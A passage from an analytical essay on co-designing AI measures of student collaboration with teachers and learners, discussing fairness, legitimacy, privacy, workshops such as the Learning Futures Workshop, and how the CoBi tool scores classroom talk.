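Omissions like these can affect what teachers notice. Worsley and colleagues describe an experiment by Van Leeuwen and colleagues in which 40 trainee teachers responded to scenarios of students working together. Those who could see which topics each group was discussing tended to focus on misunderstandings of the subject and overlook some signs of social trouble.

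The survey supports the premise that students know things outsiders miss, but it can't show how much their knowledge added. Students are likely to mention conflict when a survey asks how they deal with poor collaboration. The researchers, not the students, created and named the categories. What matters to adults at one university also may not matter to twelve-year-olds.

Students can also identify an important topic that nobody knows how to score. Worsley and colleagues offer the dimensions for students to reflect on, and say that these dimensions don't define good or bad collaboration. CLARA does score them, and the experts Xie and colleagues consulted agreed least about compatibility, the dimension that earlier research had most neglected.

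One possible objection to participation is that defining a measure requires expertise that teachers and students lack. The best evidence for this comes from Orsmond's *Self- and Peer-Assessment*, which summarises studies with Stephen Merry of first-year biology students who marked their own and each other's posters. Some students used their tutors' criteria and others wrote their own. The marks of those who wrote their own agreed no more closely with the tutors' marks, and these students tended to mark too high or too low on every criterion. One possible reason is that students and tutors both knew what "self-explanatory" meant but disagreed about how self-explanatory a poster had to be to earn a particular grade.

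This kind of expertise can be taught, at least in part. In a later study, students discussed posters from a previous year before they marked, which largely closed the gap with their tutors. A class could do the same with short recordings of groups that collaborated well and badly, if the students recorded consented. Testing specialists would still have to check whether different raters can apply the criteria consistently. Agreement with tutors is a better test for posters than for collaboration. A biology tutor can probably judge better than a first-year student whether a conclusion is justified, but a teacher at another table has no such advantage over the group in judging whether a remark was a joke.

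### Deciding which errors are worse

Fairness is one reason to involve teachers and learners, because every measure produces errors and reducing one kind often increases another. Suppose a lesson contains 20 real interruptions. On a sensitive setting, the software finds 18 of them but also flags 12 harmless overlaps, such as a friend supplying a missing word. On a cautious setting, it finds 12 and flags two overlaps. The sensitive setting produces 14 errors and the cautious one 10, so a developer who wants the fewest errors will choose the cautious one. A student who is often talked over might prefer the sensitive setting, while a student from a family in which everyone talks at once might prefer the cautious one.

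Deciding which error is worse is a value judgement, so it can't be settled by accuracy figures alone. Students bear the consequences, so they should help to make that judgement. *Fostering Human Agency in Age of AI* (Viberg, Poquet and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends involving learners and teachers in design so that tools reflect local priorities such as equity and inclusion.

But teachers and learners may not prioritise equity. If three students in a class of 28 speak Spanish together, a rule that everyone must speak English could pass by 25 votes to three. The class would then have written a measure that penalises the girl for translating. This could be harder to correct than a developer's oversight, because the school could defend the measure by citing the vote.

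The students most at risk may not take part. *Co-designing assessment tasks with students in tertiary education*, a review of 51 studies, found only four that included students from linguistically diverse backgrounds. It warns that selecting students who are already engaged can leave out other students' needs, and that having to speak up can be stressful for some students from Asian backgrounds. Teachers who volunteer may also be unrepresentative. *Practitioner Voices Summit* (2026) describes an event where teachers wrote criteria for judging AI tools. It reports that the organisers tried to recruit sceptics but probably still attracted too many people who were curious about AI.

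The fairness argument gives a say to the people who bear the errors, but they may be a minority and could be outvoted. Excluding students wouldn't remove majority norms, since a developer who has never met a Spanish speaker can still write an English-only rule. A school can rule out penalties for language, accent or disability before any vote, and privately ask the students most at risk for their views. These safeguards are sensible, but the studies of co-written criteria did not test whether participation makes errors fairer.

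### A say in the rules

The argument from legitimacy doesn't depend on participation improving the measure. Its premises are:

- A collaboration rating judges students by a norm about how people should treat each other.
- People are owed a say in the norms by which others judge them, unless there is a good reason to exclude them.
- Students have to live by this norm, and teachers have to apply and defend it.

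Teachers and students are then owed a say even if experts would have written much the same criteria. Whether an interruption is rude, for example, depends partly on what the people in the group accept. One objection is that schools constantly judge children by rules they had no part in making, such as the rules of arithmetic, but the answer to a sum doesn't depend on what the class thinks.

A more serious objection is that students will choose criteria that suit them. Meer and Chapman's *Co-creation of Marking Criteria* describes a case at the University of Cumbria in 2013, in which 24 business students, in four groups of six, ran training sessions worth 40% of their module grade. The students had a week to rewrite the staff's criteria in their own words, and then negotiated a final version with their lecturer. Their draft gave over 20% of the marks "just for turning up", and their idea of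 excellence differed from the staff's by a whole degree class.

The groups also negotiated their marks. Most had given themselves a higher mark than the one they eventually agreed with the lecturer. Three groups, all of which had over-marked themselves, got a small increase on the lecturer's original mark.

The self-interest had limited effects, though. The marks from the lecturer, the other students and the groups themselves differed by at most six percentage points. The groups may also have marked themselves generously because they counted preparation that their audience hadn't seen. That is arguably a mistake when marking a training session, but unseen work is part of collaboration. Attendance is also a better criterion for collaboration than for the quality of a presentation, although 20% still seems high.

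Learners can have a right to a say in the criteria without having the final decision, so a teacher can refuse criteria that are too easy. It also helps to settle the criteria early, as the Cumbria students did about a month before their sessions, and to have other groups apply them. But peer marking has its own problems. Orsmond reports that some students wouldn't give close colleagues the low marks they thought the posters deserved. Others who did give low marks felt a month later that the students they had marked were treating them differently.

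Students can feel involved in designing an assessment without having a say in it. According to *Motivation and Engagement in Co-Created Assessment*, many of the 143 undergraduates surveyed at a university in Dubai said that helping to write rubrics increased their ownership of their learning. A school could produce much the same feeling by running an enjoyable workshop and ignoring the results. Nearly all the Cumbria students welcomed the negotiation, but one said that the mark "seemed pre-determined". A school should therefore tell students beforehand what they can change.

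### Whether participation leads to use

The fourth argument is practical. A measure helps only if teachers and students act on it, and they are more likely to do so if it answers their questions and they trust it. Involving them in its design should make both more likely. The learning technologist Carlos Prieto, in *Can we give educators and students a real voice*, observes that data scientists and programmers don't necessarily understand what teachers and learners need. For instance, administrators and students want different things from a dashboard that measures engagement.

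Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education*, reviewed 108 papers and found that intended users had limited involvement in actual design. They warn that excluding teachers and students can lead to mistrust and to tools that don't meet their needs. That is plausible, but there is little evidence on how co-design affects use. Of the 51 studies in *Co-designing assessment tasks with students in tertiary education*, 14 reported greater engagement, but only one found that students used the criteria more while doing the work. Teachers and learners may also ask only for what existing products offer. At the teachers' summit, only 3% of the criteria treated AI as a coach for teachers.

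Helping to define the measures also takes time, which was the most common barrier in *Co-designing assessment tasks with students in tertiary education*, reported by ten studies. That time is harder to justify because explaining a ready-made rubric may bring much of the same benefit. Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of rubrics on academic performance, self-regulated learning, and self-efficacy*, found that using rubrics of any kind raised performance by about 0.4 standard deviations. Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025), in *Using rubrics for formative purposes*, then examined 15 of the better studies. In the successful ones, someone had generally explained what the rubric meant and how to use it, and students had produced work, received feedback or assessed themselves, and revised. Teachers can do all of this with a rubric that students did not help to write.

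A fair test of co-writing therefore needs a comparison group that also uses a rubric. *Co-creating rubrics* reports such a test, with 65 sport science students in two groups. The students who helped write the rubrics regulated their learning more, judging by what they said while thinking aloud. But questionnaires on self-regulation and confidence showed no significant difference between the groups, and the co-writers did better on only one of three tasks.

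Meer and Chapman report a more impressive result, with weaker students earning notably higher grades than in their other courses. But the study had no comparison group, and the students had negotiated some of those grades. The weaker students also did better than predicted on an individual report. This is more persuasive, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from writing the criteria and how much from discussing and using them.

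A teacher can explain a bad measure clearly without improving it, which is a better reason to spend lesson time on defining measures with students than a small gain in learning. The extra time can also be modest. Orsmond and Merry recommend about 45 minutes for students to write and agree on their own criteria, compared with about 30 minutes to discuss the tutors' criteria. A class could save time by editing a short draft instead of starting from nothing.

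### Comparing one school with another

If every class writes its own measure, the same behaviour can receive different ratings. In the invented points table for the filter group, clearly asking for each other's views earned 1.0 point, and the group's corrected total of 2.6 gave it a rating of 3. If another school awarded only 0.3 for asking, the same behaviour would total 1.9 and receive a 2. A university that saw the two ratings on transcripts couldn't tell that the students had behaved identically.

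One solution is for schools to share the constructs and levels while each class supplies local examples of the behaviour. Schools could then rate some of the same recordings to check that a 3 means roughly the same everywhere. If ratings must be fully comparable, a panel of teachers and students from many schools could help to write a single measure. Most students would then have a say only through representatives, which weakens the legitimacy argument but doesn't defeat it. Using one rule everywhere doesn't guarantee comparability either. If the rule misses every question asked in Spanish, its ratings won't mean the same in a bilingual school as in an English-speaking one.

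How much each objection matters depends on the purpose of the rating:

| Objection | Formative use | Summative use |
|---|---|---|
| Local measures can't be compared | Minor, unless the class changes its measure and still wants to track progress | Decisive if universities or employers compare students from different schools |
| Students choose criteria that suit them | Limited, because an easy target earns no grade, though it teaches little | Serious, because students gain marks |
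| Majorities entrench their norms | Serious, because daily feedback can pressure a minority to conform | Serious, and the minority also gets lower grades |
| Taking part costs time | Serious for a single class, which must fit it into lessons | Easier to justify if many schools share the result |
| Teachers and students lack measurement expertise | Tolerable if they treat the rating as a prompt for discussion | Serious, because grades need evidence of reliability and validity |

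The case for local control is therefore much stronger for feedback than for grades, if a class can spare the time. But the objection about majorities is still serious for feedback, so classes need to protect minorities even when nobody records a grade.

### Measures that people can understand and change

Teachers and students can't sensibly revise a measure they don't understand. If a points table deducts a point for more than ten interruptions, a class can discuss the penalty and remove it. If the explanation is a list of SHAP values for "radius" and "wal", the students have nothing to edit. CLARA's definitions are in plain language, so a class could propose a better definition of conflict. But they would need to try the new wording on some transcripts to find out how it affects the scores.

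Viberg and colleagues cite four conditions for effective human oversight of AI, proposed by Sterz and colleagues. The people overseeing it need the power to reduce a risk, enough knowledge to recognise it, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. An explanation can give teachers and learners some of that knowledge, and helping to design the measure can give them some of that power. A teacher who has only the explanation may see that interruptions count too heavily but be unable to change it. If she can help design the measure but has no explanation of it, she may give more credit for asking questions without knowing that the software misses every question in Spanish.

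Explanations also work better when people have helped to define the measure. Suppose the dashboard shows the filter group, clearly and faithfully, that it lost a point for interrupting. If the students think that talking over each other is how friends argue about a design, they have learned how to get a higher rating but not why they should want one. They could still reject the norm after discussing it, but they would know the reasons for it and have had a chance to challenge them.

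Students who help to define the measures can also put them in words that other students understand. The Cumbria students found the staff's criteria overly complicated. One called the students' version "slightly vague but much easier to follow", and another had never understood or used marking criteria before. Jonsson and colleagues suggest that difficult wording may explain why some rubrics had little effect.

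A developer could adopt a class's words without changing the measure. Suppose the students agree that good teammates "make room for others", and the dashboard prints that phrase above a score that the model calculates from talk share. The students would find this explanation more convincing than the plain label "talk share", but it would be less faithful to how the model calculates the score. Before accepting such a score, the class could test it on a recording of a group that shared its talk evenly but ignored one member's ideas.

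## How design workshops turn experience into measures

A class can agree that good teammates "make room for others" and still have no way to measure it. Someone has to decide which remarks count as making room, find examples for a model to learn from, and choose who sees the results. Chang, Tissenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Co-designing AI with Youth Partners*, describe these steps for the Learning Futures Workshop, in which high-school students imagined AI that could help them work together. Their ideas fed into the Community Builder (CoBi), a tool that gives classes feedback on how well they keep agreements such as "being respectful". The students had the most say over what the AI should be for and what it could know about them. Researchers made most of the other decisions:

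| Step | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | 30 students from three states took part | Researchers |
| Teaching | Two days on how machine learning works and whom it can harm | Researchers |
| Eliciting experiences | Students described ideal collaboration and proposed AI tools | Students, on a theme the researchers set |
| Choosing data | Students said what a tool should and shouldn't know | Students proposed limits, and researchers applied them |
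| Translating wishes into codes | Researchers matched students' remarks to behaviours that a model could detect | Researchers |
| Labelling examples | Annotators marked those behaviours in recorded group work | Researchers and annotators |
| Testing and revising | Researchers checked the design against the students' privacy limits and planned to ask students again in classroom trials | Researchers, at the time of publication |

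### Preparing people to design

The workshop ran online for three hours a day over five days in the summer of 2021. The students were in grades 9 to 12 in California, Colorado and Oklahoma, and only two identified as white. Chang and colleagues wanted to work with students from historically marginalised groups, partly because schools have long watched Black and brown students more closely than others.

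The researchers belonged to the Institute for Student-AI Teaming, which develops AI tools for small-group work in American schools. They told the students that the institute's expertise limited what it could build. The students could therefore choose among uses of AI, but they had little chance to argue that their schools needed something else. When a participant called Ricky complained that teachers "can only help so many students", the discussion was about AI that could adapt to each student, although hiring more teachers would also have addressed his complaint.

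On the first two days, the students learned the basics of machine learning, starting from AI they already used, such as the recommendations on TikTok and Instagram. A short lecture explained the difference between training, in which a model finds patterns in a large dataset, and inference, in which it applies them to new cases. Facilitators warned that a model can infer things nobody expected, as when a shop works out from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant. The students then designed an algorithm to help people collaborate on social media, first choosing what it would predict and then identifying the likes and clicks it would need. They also discussed how technology can take on society's biases, using cases such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the robot dogs that New York's police briefly deployed.

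Six hours of preparation is probably enough to learn that a model needs examples, but not to judge whether a coding scheme is reliable. Participants in *They were learning from us as we were learning from them* (Mawasi, Penuel and colleagues, 2023) had more preparation, including an eight-week online course. The eight educators and five young people were designing a school unit about AI rather than a measure. Early-career AI researchers ran stations where participants could try out technologies such as a social robot. The facilitators admitted that they had only a basic understanding of AI. The young people sometimes met separately with an adult facilitator and then took their ideas to the whole group.

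Mawasi and colleagues also brought in survey results from other students, broken down by race and gender, to help the group choose a topic. A workshop on collaboration could do the same, since a few volunteers can't represent everyone a tool will rate. Prieto describes another aid, a deck of cards with suits such as learning objectives, privacy and types of analytics. In trials, the cards gave teachers, students and developers a common language for discussing a design.

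This kind of help also steers people. According to *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026), the materials, examples and roles that researchers supply always structure participation. The researchers there tracked when each idea appeared, which let them separate participants' initial concerns from reactions to the researchers' example. Without such a record, an organiser who shows students a dashboard cannot easily tell whether they already wanted one or are responding to the example.

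### From hopes to data

On the third day, small groups discussed what ideal collaboration looks like and how AI might bring it about, without having to worry about feasibility. In one group, Eric said collaboration "should be about equity not equality", and that members should "give as much as they can" and gain as much as possible. Akil wanted help with questions he was embarrassed to ask. Esperanza said collaboration in her classroom was often "dreadful" and some people didn't take the class seriously. She hoped the more interested students could motivate the rest. Other groups proposed a friendship finder ("Tinder but for friends"), a program to match students with shared interests, and an AI that would hold disruptive classmates accountable.

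On the fourth day, the students worked out what information such tools would need. They filled in a worksheet with spaces for the form the AI would take, its actions, the inferences behind those actions and the raw data behind the inferences. For each of these, they also wrote what they hoped the AI would not do.

One group used the worksheet for a "Collaboration Matcher", which would find students good partners for group work. The participants began with a firm rule that the AI should collect no personal data from outside school. "I don't want them to know who I'm going out with," said Sam. The facilitator, a former teacher, pointed out that teachers sometimes put students with a crush on each other in the same group to motivate them. Sam replied that friendship had nothing to do with compatibility, and that he got nothing done in a history group with his friends. Chang and colleagues note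 that Sam's example shows why a matcher would need to know who is friends with whom.

The students then softened the rule. Sam said he would let the AI know if health problems made him late, though he recognised that many people would see this as an invasion of privacy. Melinda said her school already knew she was in therapy, but she still found the idea "kind of sketch". A survey at the start of the session would have recorded preferences that the students revised within about 45 minutes.

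The worksheet would also suit a workshop on measures, because participants must list what is needed to produce any score they ask for. If the students in the water-filter group wanted software to detect when a quiet member was being ignored, they would have to write down that it must identify who is speaking. They could then decide whether to let the school keep samples of their voices.

### Four attempts at a stricter assistant

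The last day's exercise came from Theatre of the Oppressed, a form of drama in which audience members step into a scene of injustice and try to change it. The students helped write scripts about problems they had faced in group work. Every scene included a virtual assistant like Amazon's Alexa, and audience members could replace only the assistant.

One group tried out an assistant that would stop disruptive students from interfering with their classmates' work. They ran the scene four times and made the assistant harsher as they went. It threatened to deduct marks, then to summon the teacher, and finally to summon parents. Afterwards Eric said the assistant would need more power to be effective, such as the ability to mute someone. Others suggested giving the disruptive student a bad grade. Alana proposed recording everything and sending the transcripts to teachers, which would also have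 revealed the kind of personal talk that Sam wanted to keep private.

Acting out a proposal showed that an assistant that polices students needs an adult to back it up, which the students might have missed on paper. But the rules of the exercise probably made punishment more likely. They allowed only the assistant to change, so nobody could try having a friend speak to the disruptive student or having the teacher set a more interesting task.

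### Five questions about who may know what

Chang and colleagues interpreted these discussions using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In this theory, people share information within settings that have their own norms, and a flow of information breaches privacy when it breaks those norms. A norm has four parts: the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which the sender shares it, such as in confidence.

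Suppose one of the students arguing about the sand tells the other that their teacher marks too harshly. The recipient is a friend, the information is criticism of a teacher, and the terms are confidential. Chang and colleagues call the recorded words *x*. A model turns them into f(x), perhaps the label "off task", and further processing can produce g(f(x)), such as a class total without names. Showing the teacher *x* would break the student's terms, and showing f(x) for that student might too, but a class total probably wouldn't. Better speech recognition can't solve this problem, because a more accurate transcript makes the breach worse.

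From the theory and the workshop, the researchers derived a "relational privacy framework" of five questions for designers. They then applied it to CoBi's agreement on respect:

| Question, in outline | Whose answer counts | Answer for "being respectful" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which relationships should the AI support? | Designers, in terms that students understand | Caring, collaborative relationships between students |
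| 2. What would people outside the group like to know, and on what terms? | Designers, researchers and other outside recipients | Academic and personal talk, both of which teachers could see |
| 3. What would students share, and on what terms? | Students | Academic talk could go to teachers, but personal details, romance and criticism of teachers should stay confidential |
| 4. Does the design send information outside the group, and does that break the agreed terms? | Designers, by comparing the answers above | Yes, because the original design sent teachers results and quotations from individual groups |
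| 5. How can people contest and renegotiate the terms? | Students and designers, over time | Left until classroom trials |

The researchers added the second question to support the design process; it didn't come from the workshop. It is useful because adults have to state what they want before they hear what students will allow.

The framework changed the tool's design so that teachers would see combined results for the whole class, and students in a group would have to approve a quotation before anyone else saw it. This is the clearest case of the students' views altering what the researchers built.

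The result for a second agreement, "moving thinking forward", is less convincing. The original proposal gave teachers selected transcripts that identified speakers and labelled talk as on-task or off-task. Chang and colleagues judged that the proposal needed no revision because students working on a task should mainly be talking about it. But the students' terms for this agreement also kept personal information confidential and let teachers see off-topic talk only under conditions such as anonymity. Students don't separate their conversation into on-task and off-task talk, and a complaint about a teacher's marking can draw in a quiet classmate. CoBi avoided the conflict, at least in the short term, by combining all its results at class level.

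### Eric's remark as four kinds of utterance

Eric's remark about equity is easy to follow from the workshop into the software, although a later table attributes it to another participant, Eno. Chang and colleagues link it to "being respectful", which CoBi's models detect through four behaviours:

- responding to others' questions or ideas
- asking others for suggestions
- complimenting or encouraging others
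- apologising for one's mistakes

Annotators labelled such remarks in recordings of group work so that models could learn to recognise them. The labels capture part of what Eric meant. Asking for suggestions gives others a chance to contribute, and responding to an idea gives something back, but apologising has much less to do with his point.

The four codes no longer reflect the distinction he started from, between equity and equality. People who "give as much as they can" will give different amounts, depending on their circumstances. The boy who wrote down the filter group's measurements may have given all he could in a discussion that was mostly in a language he was still learning, but he gets no credit under any of the codes. The codes also capture little of what each person gets, because they describe what a speaker does. For example, asking for suggestions counts even if the speaker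 ignores every answer.

Combining results for the whole class loses more of what Eric meant by equity. Suppose the members of one group receive 5, 5, 5 and 5 responses to their ideas, and those of another receive 10, 6, 4 and 0. Both groups add 20 to the class total. Equity depends on how a group shares things among its members, so a figure that leaves out the members can't show it. The students' wish for privacy therefore conflicts with Eric's wish for equity. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that class-level results leave "something to be desired" for teaching, and a separate agreement on "being equitable" was still being developed when they published.

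Esperanza's complaint about classmates who don't take the work seriously led to three of the four codes that came from Eric's remark, although she was describing a different problem. Akil's embarrassment about asking questions led to codes for giving help and asking for suggestions, under the agreement on commitment to the community. His wish for an AI that could connect him with local organisations was left for future work.

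The agreements also draw on earlier research into collaborative problem solving, so the researchers may have matched the students' hopes to behaviours they could already detect at least as much as they derived new behaviours from those hopes. This is a sensible way to build a working tool, but it gives students less influence than a table pairing hopes with codes suggests.

Chang and colleagues describe no step at which the students reviewed the codes. A short check could have revealed what the codes missed. The students could have watched 20 clips of group work and picked those that showed people giving and getting as much as they can, while annotators applied the four codes to the same clips. If the students chose ten clips, and the codes matched six of those and five of the other ten, the codes would identify what Eric meant little better than chance.

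### The pull of ordinary school

Chang and colleagues conclude that each step in building the AI brought the students' ideas closer to the way schools already work. The students began with hopes for better relationships, such as feeling respected and heard. When they considered data, their own limits on personal information ruled out some of the tools they had imagined. When they considered how a tool would work in a classroom, some ideas turned out to need teachers, administrators or parents to enforce them, so an AI meant to improve relationships between students could end up reporting students to adults.

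This fits the argument of Chang, Wong and colleagues, in *Co-design Partners as Transformative Learners*, that technologies such as AI tend to "ossify the status quo" because they address needs within an already inequitable school system. But the technical steps were not the only source of this pull, because some of what students want comes from their years in school. Students proposed an AI to control disruptive classmates on the third day, before they had considered any data. *It's Not a Daydreaming Center, it's a School* also found competing visions in students' designs for educational technology. Some were supportive spaces for mental health, community and identity, while others were for getting through self-paced courses quickly.

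Chang and colleagues regard the students' preference for confidentiality as reasonable, but they also want to encourage students to share more, for example by training teachers to respond with care and teaching students how CoBi handles their data. If students choose to share more because teachers have earned their trust, nothing is wrong with that. But if the lessons exist mainly to get more data for the tool, the designers have started trying to change students' preferences instead of the design.

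### Nursing students and their teachers

Students did the designing in the Learning Futures Workshop, so the researchers had to work out what teachers might want. In *Co-designing AI-powered learning analytics*, Alfredo, Milesi and colleagues (2025) had undergraduate nursing students and their teachers work together to design an AI system that helps students reflect on teamwork and communication after a simulated healthcare session. The students and teachers were involved from the first concept through to an evaluation after use, which covers more of the process than the five-day workshop did.

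Their perspectives differed in three areas: the goals of teaching and learning, the balance between privacy and usefulness, and how much guidance should come from people or from AI. Similar disagreements could easily arise over the filter group. A teacher might want to measure whether the students gave reasons for their design, while the students might care more about whether anyone listened. She might want to replay the argument about the sand, but they might not want her to. After a low rating, one student might prefer to hear from the software in private and another from the teacher.

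If a workshop included only students or only teachers, such disagreements would go unnoticed until the tool reached a classroom. Students and teachers in the nursing study also thought they had gained from working together. The students valued their teachers' help in refining ideas and connecting them to learning objectives. The teachers were cautious at first about involving students, but came to see it as a way to empower the students, and said they better understood responsible use of data. These opinions of the process don't show whether the resulting system assessed teamwork more accurately.

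Having teachers in the room may also make students less frank. In *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), graduate design students ran workshops on AI policy without faculty present, to make it easier to speak candidly. They discussed their own misuse of AI and the uneven enforcement of rules, and wrote ten recommendations. Students would need similar protection to say that a teacher's favourites dominate every group. Workshops on collaboration measures could sensibly start with separate meetings for teachers and students, then bring them together once each group has written down what it wants.

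### Teachers and a measure of persistence

The Learning Futures students did not write the rules for turning behaviour into a score, and as far as the published summary shows, neither did the nursing participants. Teachers came closer to doing so in *How Can We Co-Design Learning Analytics for Game-Based Assessment*, by Kim, Scianna and Knowles. The game was Shadowspect, which uses three-dimensional puzzles to assess geometry, spatial reasoning and persistence. Persistence, like respect, is a construct, so someone has to choose which actions count as evidence of it.

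The researchers selected eight maths teachers from 16 applicants, favouring those with an interest in games, classroom data and co-design. The teachers met monthly for a year, usually for two hours, or about 24 hours in total, compared with 15 for the Learning Futures students. In the sessions, "probes" prompted teachers to reflect on their experience, "toolkits" helped them make things that expressed what they wanted, and prototypes gave them early versions to try. With one toolkit, they proposed ways that persistence might appear in a student's play and explained how they would interpret each one. They also sketched possible dashboard displays.

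One teacher objected to a message telling a student that she had rotated a shape "only" eight times compared with the class. The message implied that other students got better scores because they rotated shapes more. But a student who sees the answer early needs fewer rotations than one who spins a shape at random. Someone who has watched students solve puzzles can spot this kind of error before it becomes part of a score.

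Kim, Scianna and Knowles studied how the teachers' conversation changed, using software that maps which topics come up close together. Early on, the teachers tended to connect AI with students' performance, but by the end they more often connected it with trust. One asked who writes the algorithms and what biases those people have. Another said, "I don't fully understand the math or how it works," but was willing to trust an algorithm that gave weight to what teachers value.

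The first of these teachers had become more critical. The second had good reason to trust the finished algorithm only if it used what the teachers had proposed, and she would need some way to check that. The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers changed the activities over the year, so the topics of conversation would probably have changed even if the teachers had learned nothing.

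Kim, Scianna and Knowles suggest that involving teachers can make analytics more valid. The objection to counting rotations shows how that could happen. However, they analysed what the teachers said but did not test whether the teachers' metrics identified persistent students better than metrics written by specialists alone. No students helped design the metrics, although a student is well placed to say whether she was persisting or just clicking.

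### How much say participants usually have

These projects gave participants more influence than most of the 108 studies that Alfredo and colleagues reviewed. The reviewers call participants active when they help to shape the outcome, and passive when they are consulted or observed but have little influence. Students, whom the software assesses, took part in 71% of the studies but were passive in 52%, which leaves about 19% in which they were active. Teachers took part in 59% and were active in 39%.

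The stage at which people take part matters as well. The review gives these shares of studies for students, teachers and all other participants together:

| Stage | Any involvement | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and defining the problem | 18% | 14% | 4% |
| Exploring needs | 51% | 32% | 19% |
| Generating ideas and early prototypes | 51% | 33% | 18% |
| Evaluating and refining | 56% | 25% | 31% |
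| Launching and monitoring | 10% | 6% | 5% |

Most participants join after others have defined the problem and leave before the tool is in regular use. Evaluation is the only stage with clearly more passive than active involvement. For example, a student may fill in a questionnaire about a finished dashboard and never learn whether it was changed.

Even these figures probably make participation look more common than it is. Alfredo and colleagues searched for work on human-centred design and excluded studies that didn't involve people such as teachers or students, so a product a company built without consulting anyone would not appear. "Active" is also a broad category that can include giving feedback, and it doesn't mean participants could veto a code or a use of their data. Only about a third of the studies were about schools, and more than half were about universities.

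Participants can have real influence on a design team without deciding everything. *Influence and Negotiation in Co-Designing an AI-Enhanced Multimodal Learning Analytics Platform* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with four members of a team that spent a year designing software for collaborative science and maths classes. The team relied on educators' expertise to define the problem, a stage that most studies in the review left to others, and to guide development. Roles and authority emerged as people worked together. Four interviews with team members can't show whether classroom teachers or students elsewhere would have defined the problem the same way.

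Commercial pressure can reduce teachers' and students' influence as a project goes on. In *Behind the Scenes of Co-designing AI and LA in K-12 Education*, Sperling, Stenliden and colleagues (2023) followed a Swedish company for two years as it developed a learning platform with two schools. The platform's dashboard reported on students' attendance, performance, motivation, enjoyment of lessons and well-being. Teachers and students took an active part in design decisions, but the work shifted from generating ideas with teachers to selling the platform in a crowded market. Schools didn't adopt it widely, partly because it clashed with systems they already had, and the company turned its analytics into a separate app. The process also did not adequately address the unrestricted collection of student data. Participants who help choose a dashboard's features may still have no say in how much data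 the company collects for it.

Few studies follow a tool after launch, which matters because people discover problems by using it. In *Designing a human centred learning analytics dashboard in use*, five nursing teachers used a dashboard to guide reflection with 224 students in 56 teams. They reduced the detail in its AI-powered charts to make them easier to understand, and told stories around the data to make up for its limitations. They also used the analytics to give students emotional support, which the designers had not intended. Workshop participants could not have predicted all of this before launch.

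Designers can also let users do the translation themselves. *Human-Centred Development of Indicators for Self-Service Learning Analytics* (2026) describes the Indicator Editor, which lets people build their own measures from educational data. In a study with 15 users, having this control appeared to improve transparency, trust and satisfaction. Someone who has chosen the data and the calculation knows what the resulting number means, which would have helped the maths teacher who trusted an algorithm she didn't understand. But she could still build a poor measure of persistence and trust it because she had made it.

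### Comparing co-designed measures with experts' measures

None of these studies compares a co-designed measure with one that experts designed for the same purpose. Chang and colleagues show how the privacy limits students set changed a tool, the nursing study shows where students and teachers differ, and Kim, Scianna and Knowles report teachers' criticisms of a metric. Such contributions plausibly make a measure more accurate or fairer, but that claim rests on examples and argument.

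Researchers could test whether involving students and teachers produces better measures of collaboration. Specialists would write one coding scheme for respectful collaboration, and a panel of students and teachers would write another, with the same amount of time and technical help. People, rather than software, would then apply both schemes to video of classes that had no part in writing either, so that speech recognition errors didn't affect the comparison. Straight after each session, group members would report privately whether they had been able to contribute and whether anyone had used their ideas. Observers who knew neither scheme would judge the same things from the video. The better scheme would agree more closely with both the students' reports and the observers' judgments, and would do so for quiet students and language learners as well as others.

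The test would be more informative with a third scheme, written by specialists who had read a full record of the panel's discussions but gave the panel no power to decide. If this scheme did as well as the panel's own, the gain in accuracy would come from what students and teachers know, which developers could learn by listening carefully. If the panel's scheme did better, something was probably lost when specialists turned the discussions into measures, as it was when Eric's remark about equity became a count of compliments and apologies.

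## How classes set, check and dispute the measures during use

Students and teachers learn most about a measure when it rates their own conversations, usually after the design workshops have ended. The Community Builder (CoBi), which grew out of the Learning Futures Workshop, leaves some decisions until then. Each class writes its own examples of good collaboration, sees what the software has found in its conversations, and can dispute the results.

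### From agreements to flowers on a tree

*The Community Builder (CoBi)* (Breideband, Bush and colleagues, 2023) describes four phases. In the first, the class decides what its agreements mean under four headings from the free science curriculum OpenSciEd: being respectful, being equitable, commitment to community, and moving thinking forward. Students brainstorm examples of each, the teacher leads a discussion until the class settles on a list, and small groups type the examples into a web page. *Computational Modeling of Collaborative Discourse to Enable Feedback and Reflection* (Chandler, Breideband and colleagues) reports that two middle-school classes suggested "use your manners" and "don't talk over others" for respect, and "help with no motive" for community.

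In the second phase, the groups work on a task with a microphone on each table. The software looks for signs of the agreements and combines the results across all the groups. The teacher can watch them build up live on a radar chart or as a growing tree. According to CU Boulder's *Pioneering center reimagines the role of AI in education*, blue or orange flowers may bud on the tree when students collaborate and respect their peers.

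In the third phase, the class discusses how well the talk matched the agreements. The teacher can use a time slider to show how the display looked at any point in the lesson. In the fourth phase, the teacher reveals the top-ranked "noticings", remarks the software picked out as examples of each agreement. Breideband and colleagues expect some of these to be wrong because of noise or missing context, and want students to learn from them that AI makes mistakes.

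These phases belong to a longer routine. Penuel explains in *Exploring How AI can Support Peer Assessment of Collaborative Learning* that researchers developed the routine with partner teachers, and that classes revisit their agreements throughout a unit. One unit teaches how AI helps moderate online gaming communities, so students have some preparation for questioning the software.

CoBi's models detect only good behaviour, so few flowers mean that the software found little evidence of respect, not that it found disrespect. A group whose members insulted each other could add the same number of flowers as a group that worked in silence.

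### What a class can change

In the 2023 version, the software cut the audio into ten-second chunks, and the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed them. Three RoBERTa models, one for each agreement except equity, then estimated the probability that the students' words matched that agreement. Anything above 0.5 counted as a match. A remark that scored 0.62 for respect and 0.31 for community would have counted towards respect alone.

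The class's own examples came in after this step, to help choose which remarks to display. Chandler and colleagues tested one way of doing it. A language model turns each remark and each of the class's phrases into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the software compares them by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the products, and the bottom divides by the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, which should mean the phrases have much the same meaning. The software shows only remarks that score at least .80 against one of the class's phrases. It also works through the phrases in turn, so a single popular phrase cannot supply all the examples.

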